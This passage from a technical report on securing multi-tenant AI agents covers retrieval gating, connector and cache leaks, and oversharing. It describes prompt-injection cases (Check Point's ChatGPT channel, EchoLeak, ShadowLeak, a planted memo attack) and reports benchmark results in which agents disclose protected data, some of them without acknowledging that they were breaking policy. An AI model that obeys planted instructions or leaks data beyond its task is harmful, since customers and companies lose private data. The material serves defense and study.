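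Such checks often take little time. Xu's takes 0.1 seconds per click, and Parakhin calculates that limiting each credential to 50 calls adds one renewal for every 50 calls, or 2%. A limit of 10 raises that to 10%. Interruptions may be a bigger problem. Jiang and colleagues' defense cancels the action when a relevant part of the page changes, which could happen so often on a busy website that users start approving everything without looking. A version check on the account record would interrupt a refund only when the record had changed, and that interruption is justified because the money could otherwise go to Acme's old bank.

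## How does one customer's data reach another customer's agent?

Cross-tenant leakage occurs when one tenant's data reaches another tenant's user, agent or stored state. For example, the search tool returns Birch's invoice to the agent handling Acme's refund. Nobody has attacked the agent, and the invoice is genuine and current, but it belongs to another tenant.

One customer's data can reach another customer's agent through any component that tenants share, and they share many because separate copies are expensive. *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) points out that N tenants using M language models need N × M model servers if each tenant has separate copies, but only M if they share. For 200 tenants and three models, sharing reduces the count from 600 servers to three, although busy shared servers would need more hardware than that.

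### Relevance and permission

Two customers' invoices for the same product and amount match a query almost equally well, and a search tool's ranking doesn't depend on who owns them. Arceo and Narsing call this the relevance-authorization gap. Keyword and hybrid search have this gap as much as embedding search does, because all three score only relevance.

Secure retrieval needs another condition. For a query q from user u over a collection D, the search should return only

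{d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit}

Here θ is the score a document must exceed to count as a match, and P is a policy that permits or denies each user access to each document. Birch's invoice scores above θ, but P denies every user at Acme access to it. Enforcing P as part of the search is called retrieval gating. Since P depends on the user as well as the company, it can also give Acme's employees access to different documents.

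Telling the model to use only Acme's documents is a much weaker safeguard. The model would have to notice that a document belongs to another customer, and a price list or support note may not name its owner. Arceo and Narsing assume that a model may reveal anything in its context, so they require the check to happen before the software assembles the context.

The software should also take the tenant's identity from the logged-in session and let the model choose only the search terms. If the model fills in the customer's name itself, a confusing email or a planted note could lead it to write "Birch" while working for another customer, and the search would then return Birch's data.

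### Filtering after the search or during it

Software can apply the policy to the search results, or the database can apply it while searching. Suppose the billing agent asks for the five best matches for Acme's invoice, and these are the nine documents that match best:

| Rank | Document | Owner | Filter after search | Filter during search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invoice for the same product | Birch | Removed | Skipped |
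| 2 | Order form | Acme | Returned | Returned |
| 3 | Invoice for the same product | Cedar | Removed | Skipped |
| 4 | Payment reminder | Birch | Removed | Skipped |
| 5 | Delivery note | Acme | Returned | Returned |
| 6 | The invoice Acme paid twice | Acme | Never fetched | Returned |
| 7 | Receipt | Cedar | Never fetched | Skipped |
| 8 | Receipt for the first payment | Acme | Never fetched | Returned |
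| 9 | Receipt for the second payment | Acme | Never fetched | Returned |

A system that filters after the search fetches the top five documents, removes the three that belong to other tenants and is left with two. One that filters during the search continues down the ranking until it has five documents that Acme's user may see. Neither method leaks anything, but with the first one the agent never sees the invoice it needs and might tell the user that the invoice doesn't exist.

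A common workaround is to fetch more than five results and then filter. If Acme owns a share s of the documents that match about equally well, fetching m of them gives on average

m × s

permitted results. With s = 1%, the search would have to fetch 500 documents to expect five of Acme's. Small tenants in a large shared index therefore lose the most.

Arceo and Narsing measured this loss with a database that can't filter while it searches. The software fetched five times as many passages as it needed and then removed those of other tenants. Recall, the share of the right passages that the search found, was 100% with 100 passages in the collection, but fell to 10% with 1,000, 1% with 10,000 and 0.2% with 50,000. The filter still blocked every unauthorized passage and took less than 3 milliseconds. Databases that filtered during the search kept recall at 100% at every collection size, and Arceo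 and Narsing recommend those for real deployments.

Removing other tenants' documents can also improve the results. Another test used artificial embeddings in which different tenants' documents were very similar. Without gating, 52% of queries returned another tenant's data, and often the top result wasn't relevant. With gating, a relevant document always ranked first. Precision, the share of returned passages that were relevant, rose from 20% to 43%, but that gain is probably less meaningful because filtering after the search shortens the list. A separate index for each tenant also ranked a relevant document first every time, yet its precision was 20%.

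### A test of gating with three tenants

For their main experiment, Arceo and Narsing created three artificial tenants (finance, engineering and legal), each with 100 documents and some overlap in subject. They compared four set-ups, with or without gating and with the agent's loop running on either the client (the customer's own software) or the provider's server. Each set-up received 300 ordinary queries and 300 cross-tenant probes, such as a finance user asking for engineering documents. It also received 90 prompt-injection probes, in which, for example, the user claimed another role or told the model to override its instructions.

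The cross-tenant leakage rate is

probes that returned at least one unauthorized passage ÷ all cross-tenant probes

| Agent's loop runs on | Gating | Cross-tenant leakage rate | Injection probes that leaked | Mean response time for ordinary queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client | No | 98–100% | 80% | 4.2 seconds |
| Server | No | 98–100% | 62% | 7.6 seconds |
| Client | Yes | 0% | 0% | 3.9 seconds |
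| Server | Yes | 0% | 0% | 6.9 seconds |

The leak rates without gating were high largely because each probe asked for something another tenant owned, and the search found it. Ordinary users mostly ask about their own data, so their queries would probably leak less often, though similar invoices across tenants could still cause leaks. The rates also include data that the search returned but the model did not repeat to the user.

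Gating stopped the injection probes because the policy doesn't depend on the model. A user can get the model to request Birch's invoices, but the database still won't return them.

Client-side gating also had a leakage rate of 0%, so these figures don't show the benefit of running the loop on the server. A customer controls the client and could alter it to skip the gated search, which would bring the leaks back. On the server, the customer can choose what to ask but can't change how the search runs. Running the loop there added about three seconds to each response in these tests, and at high load the server-side set-ups handled roughly half as many queries per second.

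Gating added about 19 milliseconds to a search, including 14 to confirm the user's identity with a login server. The gated set-ups in the table were slightly faster than the ungated ones only because the outside model service's response times varied by much more than 19 milliseconds.

Zero leaks in 300 probes would, by itself, be compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 1%. Arceo and Narsing make the stronger claim that no query can leak another tenant's documents through retrieval. This holds only if the login system connects each user to the right tenant, every document carries the right owner from the moment it enters the index, and the database applies the filter as instructed. If an employee uploads Birch's contract under Acme's name, the filter will let Acme retrieve it every time. A filter can also use outdated permissions, as with the search indexes that update only hourly.

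The guarantee doesn't cover a compromised server, a dishonest operator, anything the model learned in training, or leaks through timing and caches. Both researchers work at Red Hat, and they tested OGX, the open-source software their paper presents. They report that companies in several industries use it, but their experiment used artificial data and a simplified login.

### Connectors and the Asana flaw

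A connector lets an agent read or change data held by another service. If the connector uses a credential that covers every tenant, the service can't determine which tenant's user made a request, so the connector itself has to limit access to that tenant's data. If it fails to do so, data can leak between tenants, which Arceo and Narsing call tool-mediated disclosure.

Asana, which makes software for managing projects, released a connector with a flaw of this general kind in 2025. The connector used the Model Context Protocol and let customers work with their Asana data from AI applications such as ChatGPT. Security company UpGuard (2025) gives the main dates:

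- On May 1, Asana released the connector. The bug appears to have been present from the beginning.
- On June 4, Asana discovered the bug, took the connector offline and corrected the code.
- On June 16, Asana notified every customer with a user who had used the connector.

The feature was optional. Asana kept it disabled from June 5 through June 17, then reset all connections, so customers had to reconnect by hand, according to SANS's *NewsBites* (2025), a security newsletter.

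Asana told customers that the bug could have exposed information from their accounts to other users of the connector. The exposure was limited to projects, teams, tasks and other items within each user's permissions. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* lists discussions and uploaded files among the material at risk, and reports that Asana told another outlet the bug affected roughly 1,000 customers. That was less than 1% of Asana's more than 130,000 paying customers.

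Asana confirmed the bug and the possible exposure but said there had been no hack. UpGuard found no indication that anyone had exploited the bug or viewed another company's data. TechRadar's statement that the connector "was leaking data for a month" therefore goes beyond the evidence.

The technical cause is also uncertain. Jessica Lyons reported in The Register that Asana gave no details of the coding error in its incident report. A SANS commentator attributed the flaw to incomplete enforcement of access control. That explanation fits the symptoms, but Asana hadn't confirmed it in the report.

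An agent could have sent an ordinary query through a connector that its customer had approved and received another customer's task list. Asana asked customers to check what they had recently accessed and delete anything that belonged to someone else. Fixing the server couldn't remove any copies that agents had saved.

### Sessions and caches

An agent can also mix two tenants' data in one conversation. Suppose a support employee at the software company, who is allowed to work on any customer's account, asks the billing agent about Birch and then about Acme. Both searches are permitted, but Birch's documents are still in the context when the agent writes to Acme. Arceo and Narsing recommend storing conversation state separately for each tenant and checking authorization again on every turn. Starting a new session whenever the tenant changes would also remove the previous tenant's data from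 the context.

Files can outlast a task in the same way. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, a security blog post, describes how all the custom versions of ChatGPT that a person used shared one container, a closed-off environment for running code. A public version could read and overwrite files the person had given to a private one. OpenAI fixed this in May 2024. Each user had a separate container, so no data passed between customers. But if a container served Acme and then Birch without being emptied, Birch's agent could read and overwrite Acme's files.

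*Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes destroying a session's content as soon as the session ends. In 72 tests of ways this could fail, the method's average success rate was about 77%, so deletion can add a layer of protection, but tenants still need separate session storage.

A *response cache* stores finished answers and reuses them when the same question comes in again. If someone at Acme asks "What is our refund limit?" and the cache files the answer under the question alone, a user at Birch who asks the same thing will get Acme's limit. The second request triggers no search, so retrieval gating has nothing to filter. The cache has to file each answer under the tenant as well as the question, and also under the user if a tenant's employees have different permissions. Some caches match questions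 by meaning instead of exact wording, which makes accidental matches more likely.

A shared model server can leak information through timing even if it never returns another tenant's text. To save work, the server may cache its intermediate calculations, so that when two requests begin with the same words, it processes the shared beginning only once. If a request contains n tokens and the cache already covers the first c, the time before the answer starts is roughly

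a + b(n − c)

where a is a fixed delay and b is the processing time per token. An outsider could send a guess at the beginning of another tenant's request and time the reply. A fast reply would suggest that somebody had recently sent the same words.

Timing attacks become more dangerous when an attacker can guess a secret one piece at a time. A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, but if the delay reveals each correct digit separately, the attacker needs at most 40 guesses. This is harder in practice because network delays vary, many caches match only longer blocks of text, and each guess enters the cache, which makes repeated measurements unreliable.

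Giving each tenant a separate cache closes this leak but makes the server repeat some work. The server can still reuse its calculations for the company's own instructions and tool descriptions across tenants, because every tenant's requests start with them and they contain no information about any tenant.

### The cross-account channel in ChatGPT

Tenants may also share internal services that never handle customer data in normal use. On September 8, 2026, the security company Check Point Research published *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*, by Alexey Bukhteyev, about one such service at OpenAI. CNews' *Чужую почту в Gmail можно читать с помощью ChatGPT* (2026), a Russian news report, dates the discovery to June.

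ChatGPT runs code in a container that has no direct connection to the internet or to other accounts' containers. The code sometimes needs extra software packages, so OpenAI let the containers fetch them from an internal package service. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that containers could also attach notes to items in that service, and that any other account's container could read the notes. Two accounts that OpenAI had separated could therefore exchange messages through the package service.

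To access a victim's data, the attacker needed both the channel and influence over the victim's session. According to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026), the attacker could gain that influence if the victim pasted in a malicious prompt, continued a shared conversation that already contained the instruction, or used a custom version of ChatGPT with the instruction hidden in its settings. After that, one ordinary message from the victim was enough. In Check Point's demonstration, ChatGPT answered the visible question and, in the same turn, picked up the attacker's task, read email from the victim's connected Gmail account and passed the result back through the channel.

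CNews writes that ChatGPT mistakenly let some Gmail users read other people's mail, but its account omits the planted instruction. The possible damage also depended on which services the victim had connected. A session without Gmail could still have exposed the conversation and its files, but not the inbox.

The victim had little chance to notice. Mynavi News' *ChatGPTを悪用して他人のGmailを秘密裏に閲覧、OpenAIが対策を実施* (2026) reports that a small label showed that ChatGPT had communicated with Gmail, but only after ChatGPT had read the mail. Where available, the "Always ask" setting makes ChatGPT request approval before a connected application acts.

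OpenAI confirmed that it had shut down the package service involved, and the channel no longer worked by the time Check Point finished its report. The shutdown closed one route out of the victim's session, but it didn't stop models from following planted instructions, so an attacker who can still plant one will look for another way to get the data out. eSecurity Planet compares the case with ShadowLeak, a 2025 demonstration by the security company Radware in which instructions in an email led a ChatGPT agent to send data from an inbox to the attacker's server.

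Check Point warns that other AI platforms may have similar weaknesses. That is plausible, because many services that run code need to install packages, but the demonstration involved only ChatGPT.

### Leakage in both directions

In Check Point's demonstration, messages carried the attacker's task into the victim's session and the victim's email out of it. Other shared components can also expose a tenant's data to someone who shouldn't see it, or let a tenant's content change what another tenant's agent does. In the Acme case, Birch's invoice causes both harms at once.

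A malicious tenant could do this on purpose. An attacker normally needs an email, a support ticket or some other way in to plant a false document in a company's private files, but needs only an account if the index is shared and has no gating. Birch could upload a page about new refund procedures, worded to match other customers' likely questions, as in the PoisonedRAG attack, so that their agents retrieve it.

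Retrieval gating prevents both the exposure and the poisoning in this case, because Acme's agent can't retrieve Birch's page. It doesn't help if the company relabels shared content as its own. For example, the billing agent might learn a procedure from a task at Birch and save it as a skill for every customer. The gate would then allow the skill to be retrieved for any customer, including any false step that came from Birch.

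A shared component therefore needs rules about writing as well as reading. If OpenAI's containers could only have fetched packages from the internal service, an attacker couldn't have used the service to leave tasks for the victim's session or collect the results. Timing leaks are an exception to the two-way pattern because they reveal something about another tenant's requests without putting anything into that tenant's context.

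### Separate stores or one store with filters

Companies can keep all tenants' documents in one index and filter every search by tenant, give each tenant its own index but share the model, or separate everything.

| Design | What keeps tenants apart | Typical failure | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared index with filters | A policy check on every search | A search that lacks the filter, or a document with the wrong owner | Lowest |
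| An index for each tenant and a shared model | Sending each search to the right index | A search that goes to the wrong index | More indexes to maintain |
| A separate index and model for each tenant | Separate systems and credentials | A misused credential, or a logging service that tenants still share | Highest |

A shared index is the easiest to get wrong, because a search without the tenant filter still returns plausible results, and nobody would notice the mistake when testing with one customer's data. If tenants have separate indexes, a search that doesn't specify an index will normally fail with an error. A company that uses a shared index can get some of the same protection by making the database reject any query that doesn't specify a tenant. OGX repeats the check at several points, including when a request arrives and when the storage system reads the data, so one forgotten check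 doesn't expose everything.

Burnat (2026), in *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion*, says large commercial services mostly follow the middle design, with one index per tenant and a shared model. In his analysis, retrieval reveals nothing about an index to other tenants as long as access control works. He says access control can fail when a misconfigured router sends a search to the wrong index or when an index is shared too broadly. With separate indexes, the software therefore still has to check permissions, but it does so when choosing the index instead of for every document.

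Some researchers have proposed adding random noise to search scores so that a user can't work out whether a particular document is in the index. Burnat shows why this can't replace access control. If a service limits the privacy loss for each account to ε, a standard measure in which higher means less privacy, then k accounts that pool their results against the same index face a limit of only about

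√k × ε

With ε = 1, the formula gives about 3.2 for ten accounts and 7.1 for fifty. Accounts are cheap, so an attacker who has reached the wrong index can open more. The formula applies to services that add a particular kind of noise, and it covers the search results but not the model's answers.

Completely separating tenants protects against more failures, including timing leaks through a shared model, but it costs much more. Zhang, Wang and colleagues propose giving each department of an organization its own model instance and document store. They estimate that the hardware for one large model costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars. They report a defense success rate of 92% in 55 attack tests on this design, and attribute the remaining risk to misconfigured credentials and shared logging. A log that collects every tenant's prompts in one place can undo much of the separation, and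 it is easy to overlook because the agents never read it.

For the billing agent, a shared model with a separate index for each customer is probably sensible, because the documents contain bank details and an index costs far less than a model. A tenant with unusually sensitive data, such as a hospital, might reasonably pay for its own model server as well. A company with thousands of very small tenants may find separate indexes impractical and choose a shared index with filters that run during the search.

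With any of these designs, the company can test the boundary between tenants by creating two artificial tenants, giving each a document with a unique phrase, and regularly trying to retrieve each document from the other tenant's account. The test should cover connectors, caches and saved memories as well as search. Asana's bug went undiscovered for about five weeks, and a test like this might have found it sooner, depending on the bug's details.

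## Why can an agent disclose data it was allowed to read?

The billing agent can send the sales team's remarks about Acme to a user at Acme even when tenants are kept apart. It is allowed to read the remarks and to email that user, but the sales team wrote the remarks for colleagues. The remarks are an example of over-shared context, which is data that the agent is allowed to read but that exceeds what the current task, user or recipient should receive.

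### Permission to read and permission to use

An access list doesn't cover what readers may do with a document's contents. Employees usually use their own judgment about this. Someone who reads that Acme could get a 20% discount knows not to mention it when confirming a refund.

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that sharing information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. In an example from *Loose Lips* (2026), a patient's medical data may properly go to a physician but not to a bank's loan officer. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) lists five things that matter: who the data is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of data it is and the conditions for sharing it.

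Dong and colleagues turn this idea into a test for tool calls. Let d be a piece of data, s its source, p the purpose of the task, r the recipient and f the argument that would carry the data. A call violates the policy if

present(d, context) and generated(d, f) and not allow(s, d, p, r, f)

The first condition means that d is in the context, and the second means that f contains d or something derived from it. In the Acme email, d is the remark about the discount, s is the account record, p is confirming a refund, r is the user at Acme and f is the body of the email. If r were a sales manager preparing for a call with Acme, the same remark could be fine. An access list can't distinguish the two cases because it covers only the data and who may read it.

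A bug in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, involved this distinction. Companies can set a policy that stops Copilot from processing email labeled confidential, even for users who may read it. In January 2026, customers reported that Copilot Chat was processing labeled messages anyway. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that the bug affected the Sent Items and Drafts folders, and that Microsoft was rolling out a fix by February 10. In ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, a Microsoft spokesperson says the bug didn't give anyone access to information they weren't authorized to see. That is plausible, since users had written the messages themselves, but Copilot still processed email that the policy barred it from using.

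### How often agents overshare without an attacker

Fu and colleagues simulated 125 office tasks in which an agent searches email, chats and meeting records and then writes to someone. In the standard version, the agent could find four pieces of information that the recipient needed and four that the recipient shouldn't receive. Agents disclosed at least one of the four inappropriate pieces in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases, depending on the model. They leaked more when writing to superiors than to subordinates, and generally less to outsiders than to colleagues. The agents seem to distinguish roughly between risky and safe recipients, but not to judge which facts are appropriate for each person.

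An agent that discloses one sensitive entry is also more likely to disclose others. Grok-3, the worst model, disclosed 26.7% of the sensitive entries. If each disclosure were independent, it would have disclosed at least one of four in about 71% of cases, but it did so in only 50.9%.

Newer agents still leak data they were allowed to read. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 tasks in applications such as email, calendars and shared documents. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked data in 32.5% of tasks, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent software did so in 94.4%. In one example, a human resources employee asks an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to send an update about a job candidate. The agent finds a background check and includes details from it in its message to the hiring manager.

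These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because Guo and colleagues reworded the instructions to encourage oversharing without requesting it. For instance, they asked for a message that the recipient could understand without other documents. Language models decided which items were off limits, although an item counted only if three simulated people with different attitudes to privacy all objected to sharing it.

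On average, agents leaked credit card information 17.1% of the time and personal preferences 84.7% of the time. Models seem to have learned to protect data that looks secret. The sales team's remark that Acme may leave doesn't look secret, so an agent could easily mistake it for useful background.

### How protected data enters a valid tool call

Dong and colleagues used an attack they call Claw in Plain Sight to test whether an outsider's text can make oversharing more likely without changing the task or the tool. The agent must draft a product offer for a launch review, and its context includes an invented customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation. Company policy bars those values from the offer. An untrusted memo, which could be a compliance note or a retrieved checklist, claims that the review requires them, and the tool's format has room for them.

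If the model treats the memo as true, it copies the values into the call's arguments. The user wanted that call, and it passes both the name check and the form check.

The researchers tested five models under six levels of pressure and four versions of the policy. The pressure ranged from empty fields without a memo to a claim that the head of compliance had overruled the policy. Each model ran once on every combination, for a total of 120 sessions. The table shows how many sessions leaked at least one protected value.

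| Model | No visible rule | General rule to minimize data | Four fields forbidden | Fields forbidden, and policy outranks memos | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 15 of 24 (62.5%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 11 of 24 (45.8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 18 of 24 (75.0%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 11 of 24 (45.8%) |
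| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 5 of 24 (20.8%) |
| All models | 20 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 60 of 120 (50.0%) |

The strictest policy stopped both DeepSeek models from leaking, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked as often under that policy as with no visible rule. So a company can't assume that wording which works on one model will work on another. With six sessions per cell, the table is too small to rank the models. Haiku's low total is especially doubtful, because the software could extract arguments from only 14 of its 24 responses and searched for leaks only in those.

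Sessions that leaked usually disclosed most of the profile, with an average of 3.25 of its four values. Reading only the models' explanations would not reliably reveal a leak. The two DeepSeek models leaked in 26 sessions and never wrote that they were making an exception to the policy.

A model could also use a forbidden value without copying it, for example by offering luxury products to customers with high incomes. To test for this, Dong and colleagues gave the DeepSeek models the same task, varying only the income ($75,000, $175,000 or $275,000). They ran each income five times per model at two levels of pressure, making 60 calls in total.

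The results don't show that income affected the models' output. Outputs differed in 58 of 60 comparisons between calls with different incomes, but they also differed in all 120 comparisons between calls with the *same* income, mostly in the wording of free text and in a field for the review's status. The models vary their output from run to run, so a difference between two calls doesn't show that income caused it. The product tier, where an effect would matter most, was "standard" in all 60 calls. The strongest association with income in any relevant field had a p-value of 0.118, which means that chance alone would produce one at least that strong about 12% of the time.

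To check whether their test could have missed an effect, Dong and colleagues ran a control in which the policy allowed the models to choose a standard, premium or luxury tier according to income. Both models did so correctly in all 30 calls, so the method could detect influence when it was present. The negative result covers only two models and one task. None of the 60 calls copied the income figure either, but the same models had leaked in 5 of 12 sessions under the same policy in the main experiment. Leak rates may therefore depend heavily on details of the prompt.

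The customers were invented, and the software recorded each proposed call without sending it. The study therefore shows that models will write protected data into valid calls, but it doesn't show that any real customer's data has leaked this way.

### How an agent comes to have too much to disclose

Many agents work through a *service account*, a login that belongs to software instead of a person. Developers often give it access to everything that any user might need, so the agent can disclose records that the service account can read but the current user can't. Suppose a trainee at the software company asks the billing agent why Acme's last refund took so long. The search tool, running under the service account, returns a note about a fraud investigation that the trainee isn't allowed to open, and the agent acts as a confused deputy by summarizing it for the trainee.

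A long session can cause the same problem even if the user is allowed to read everything in it. A sales manager might spend the morning using the agent to prepare for Acme's contract renewal and tell it the lowest price the manager's company would accept. That afternoon, in the same session, the manager asks the agent to email Acme about a refund. The price is still in the context, although the agent doesn't need it for the email. Fu and colleagues give revealing such a price during a negotiation as an example of the mistakes models make.

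Agents that share a memory pool can also pass data to each other without sharing a session. If access to the pool is restricted only by company, an agent that answers customers can recall what the finance team's agent saved. Finer restrictions help only if they apply to every way of reading the memory.

### One memory service with two sets of rules

Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested those boundaries in MemClaw, a commercial memory service that several of them work on. MemClaw can limit an entry to one agent or to a group of agents, called a fleet. The test used four fleets of six agents within one tenant. One agent in each fleet saved two secrets, one that its whole fleet could read and one that only it could read. All 24 agents then tried to read all eight secrets. The rules allowed 28 of these 192 attempts and prohibited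 164.

| Way of reading | Prohibited attempts that returned the secret | Permitted attempts that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup by the entry's identifier | 164 of 164 | 0 of 28 |
| Search by meaning, filtered by fleet | 72 of 164 (44%) | 4 of 28 (14%) |

The lookups behind the 164 of 164 result used a tenant key, a credential that can read everything in the tenant by design. The result therefore doesn't by itself show that MemClaw broke its own rules. It does show what happens when a company gives all its agents such a key, which amounts to using one broad service account.

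Margalit and colleagues tested whether the rules worked for narrower credentials by making a few lookups with keys that each belonged to a particular agent. One agent received an entry from another fleet even though its trust level was too low to read other fleets' entries. MemClaw had identified the agent correctly, but its lookup code did not use that identity and checked only that the entry belonged to the right tenant. Any agent in the tenant could therefore read an entry if it had the entry's identifier, which it might get from a message or another entry.

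The researchers made these measurements on May 30, 2026, and MemClaw's operator fixed the lookup code the next day. In a new test with agents' own keys, MemClaw refused all 36 prohibited lookups and allowed all 36 by agents with sufficient trust. The fix applied to lookups, not search, and a tenant key still gives access to everything. The 44% for search isn't a general rate, because in another of the researchers' experiments, search returned nothing in 80 attempts by agents outside the fleet.

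Margalit and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluated their own product. They published records of the main tests and of the repair, but the service has since changed, so nobody can repeat the small test that revealed the flaw. All the tests took place within one tenant, so they provide no evidence about leaks between customers.

### EchoLeak and the reach of one email

Broad read access also increases the damage a successful prompt injection can do. EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an outsider start an attack by emailing hidden instructions to an employee, who didn't have to click on anything. According to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), Copilot could read the email in the background, follow the instructions, collect sensitive internal data and hide where the instructions had come from.

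Aim Security, which found the flaw, reports on its disclosure page, Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, that the attack could extract anything in Copilot's context. This included the whole chat history, any files and messages Copilot had fetched from the targeted company's Microsoft account, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of users and organizations. Any excess context therefore gave the attacker more to take. If the assistant had been able to read only one calendar, the same email would have exposed only that calendar.

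Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft tried a fix in April, found related problems in May and had completed the repair by June 11, when Aim published its findings. A Microsoft spokesperson told Goldman that the company had dealt with the issue before it affected any customers and that customers didn't need to do anything. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a Spanish government record of the flaw, rates its severity as critical, at 9.3 out of 10. Aim sells protection against such attacks and recommends its own product on its page.

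In a general article on prompt injection the following month, Microsoft (2025) wrote that these attacks rely on an application having the same access as its user. It recommends more fine-grained permissions and labels that keep sensitive files away from Copilot. Microsoft also blocks known ways of sending data out, such as images whose web addresses contain stolen text, so an injection that gets past the filters may still fail.

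### What the remedies fix and what they cost

*Acting with the user's own permissions* solves the service account problem, so the trainee's search would no longer return the fraud note. But it wouldn't have stopped EchoLeak, because an employee's permissions may cover years of email and thousands of shared files. It also doesn't protect the remarks about Acme when the agent's user is a salesperson who is allowed to read them. A user's permissions can also be broader than the company wants the assistant's to be. In a case reported in TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*, a company's connector kept an AI assistant out of its internal documentation. An employee asked whether a personal access token would work instead, and it did.

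Limiting an agent to its user's permissions also makes it less useful, because some tasks legitimately need data that the user can't see. The billing agent may have to check a customer's fraud score before it pays them, but the customer shouldn't be able to read that score. A separate program can check the score and return only "approved" or "refused," but somebody has to build it. Agents that run overnight have no current user whose permissions they could use, so they need their own accounts with narrow permissions.

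*Retrieving only the needed fields* keeps excess data out of the context. TechRadar's article describes a coding assistant that needed one access token but read the entire file containing it, in ten sessions over three weeks. The file also held production passwords and a credential for the human resources system, and the assistant sent the whole file to an outside AI service each time. A tool that returned only the token would have prevented this. This description comes from NordLayer, a security company whose product detected the incident. For Acme's refund, the account tool could return the payee and bank account without the sales team's remarks.

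But field limits require developers to know in advance which fields a task needs. If a customer asks why a refund is smaller than expected, an agent that can read only the payee and the bank account can't answer. It could request more fields one at a time, but that would take extra tool calls, and a planted memo could lead it to request too many. Field limits also can't separate useful facts from sensitive ones in the same paragraph of a meeting transcript.

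*Starting a fresh context for each task* would keep the renewal price out of the afternoon's email, and would have left less chat history for EchoLeak to expose. Users would have to repeat background information, or the agent would have to fetch it again. A fresh context doesn't prevent leaks of sensitive data that the agent finds during the task, which Fu and colleagues' tests measured. It also doesn't help if the agent saved the price to memory and recalls it in the new session.

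*Checks on recipients* come closest to determining whether this person should receive this information. Dong and colleagues built a monitor that compares each value in a call with its permitted purposes and destinations. In a small test with prearranged calls, it blocked all 21 prohibited calls and allowed all three permitted ones. It recognizes only exact values and a few conversions that developers have registered, so it would miss a paraphrase, such as an email that reveals the sales team's worry by saying "we would hate to lose you as a customer."

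A person who reviews an agent's message before it is sent can catch a sentence that discloses sensitive information. Microsoft points out that Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the user has to approve and send it. Reviewing every message takes time, and the reviewer has to know that the information is sensitive.

Companies could instead rely on a more cautious model, but caution can make an agent less useful. Fu and colleagues measured how much of the necessary information each agent passed on as well as how often it leaked:

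| Model | Cases with a leak | Necessary information passed on |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8% | 53.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.3% | 76.9% |
| GPT-4o | 21.3% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 93.0% |
| Grok-3 | 50.9% | 95.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 leaked least often but left out almost half of what its recipients needed. Across all models and kinds of recipient, agents that passed on more necessary information also tended to leak more, with a moderate correlation of about 0.4. Some models balanced the two better than others. For example, GPT-4o leaked as often as DeepSeek-V3 but passed on ten percentage points more of the necessary information.

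For routine messages, a company can avoid much of this trade-off. Ordinary software could write the billing agent's refund confirmation by filling in a fixed template with the invoice number, amount and date. The model wouldn't write the email, so the sales team's remarks couldn't get into it. Customers would receive a less personal message, and an employee or an agent with tighter checks would have to handle any question the template didn't cover.

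## What should a trust model record about retrieved content and stored state?

A fixed template keeps the sales team's remarks out of Acme's confirmation email because a developer decided in advance which facts a customer may see. The software around an agent usually has no such information about the text the agent retrieves or the entries it saves. To supply that information, a company has to decide what it trusts and then attach a record to each item the agent reads.

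A trust model is a statement of which components a system relies on, what an attacker can write or read, and which outcomes the system must prevent. For the billing agent, it might look like this:

- The company relies on its login system, its customer database, the payment service and the software that assembles the context and checks calls. It doesn't rely on the language model's judgment.
- An attacker can write support tickets, emails and uploaded documents, and can read any reply the agent sends them.
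- The agent must not pay any account except the customer's current one, show one customer's data to another, or send internal remarks outside the company.

Published trust models assume very different attackers. *Agenra* assumes an attacker who can place instructions in documents, messages and tool results. It requires the system to block forbidden calls even if the agent proposes them deliberately, and it relies on the application's developers to classify sources correctly. Zhang and colleagues, who studied approvals for outdated files, assume an attacker who sends only harmless text but controls timing, for example by canceling a request halfway.

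Their main experiment had two tenants, Alpha and Beta, on one model server. The server cached its calculations for the instructions and tool descriptions that both tenants shared. When loading those calculations failed partway through Alpha's request, the server's index still listed all of them as available. Beta's request then used parts of the cache that the server had never filled, and the model produced a correctly formatted tool call that named Alpha as the tenant. This happened in all ten runs, with no malicious text for a filter to catch. The researchers recorded the calls without executing them. A real service would act on the wrong tenant only if it took the tenant's name from the model instead of the login.

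### A sound search tool can return false text

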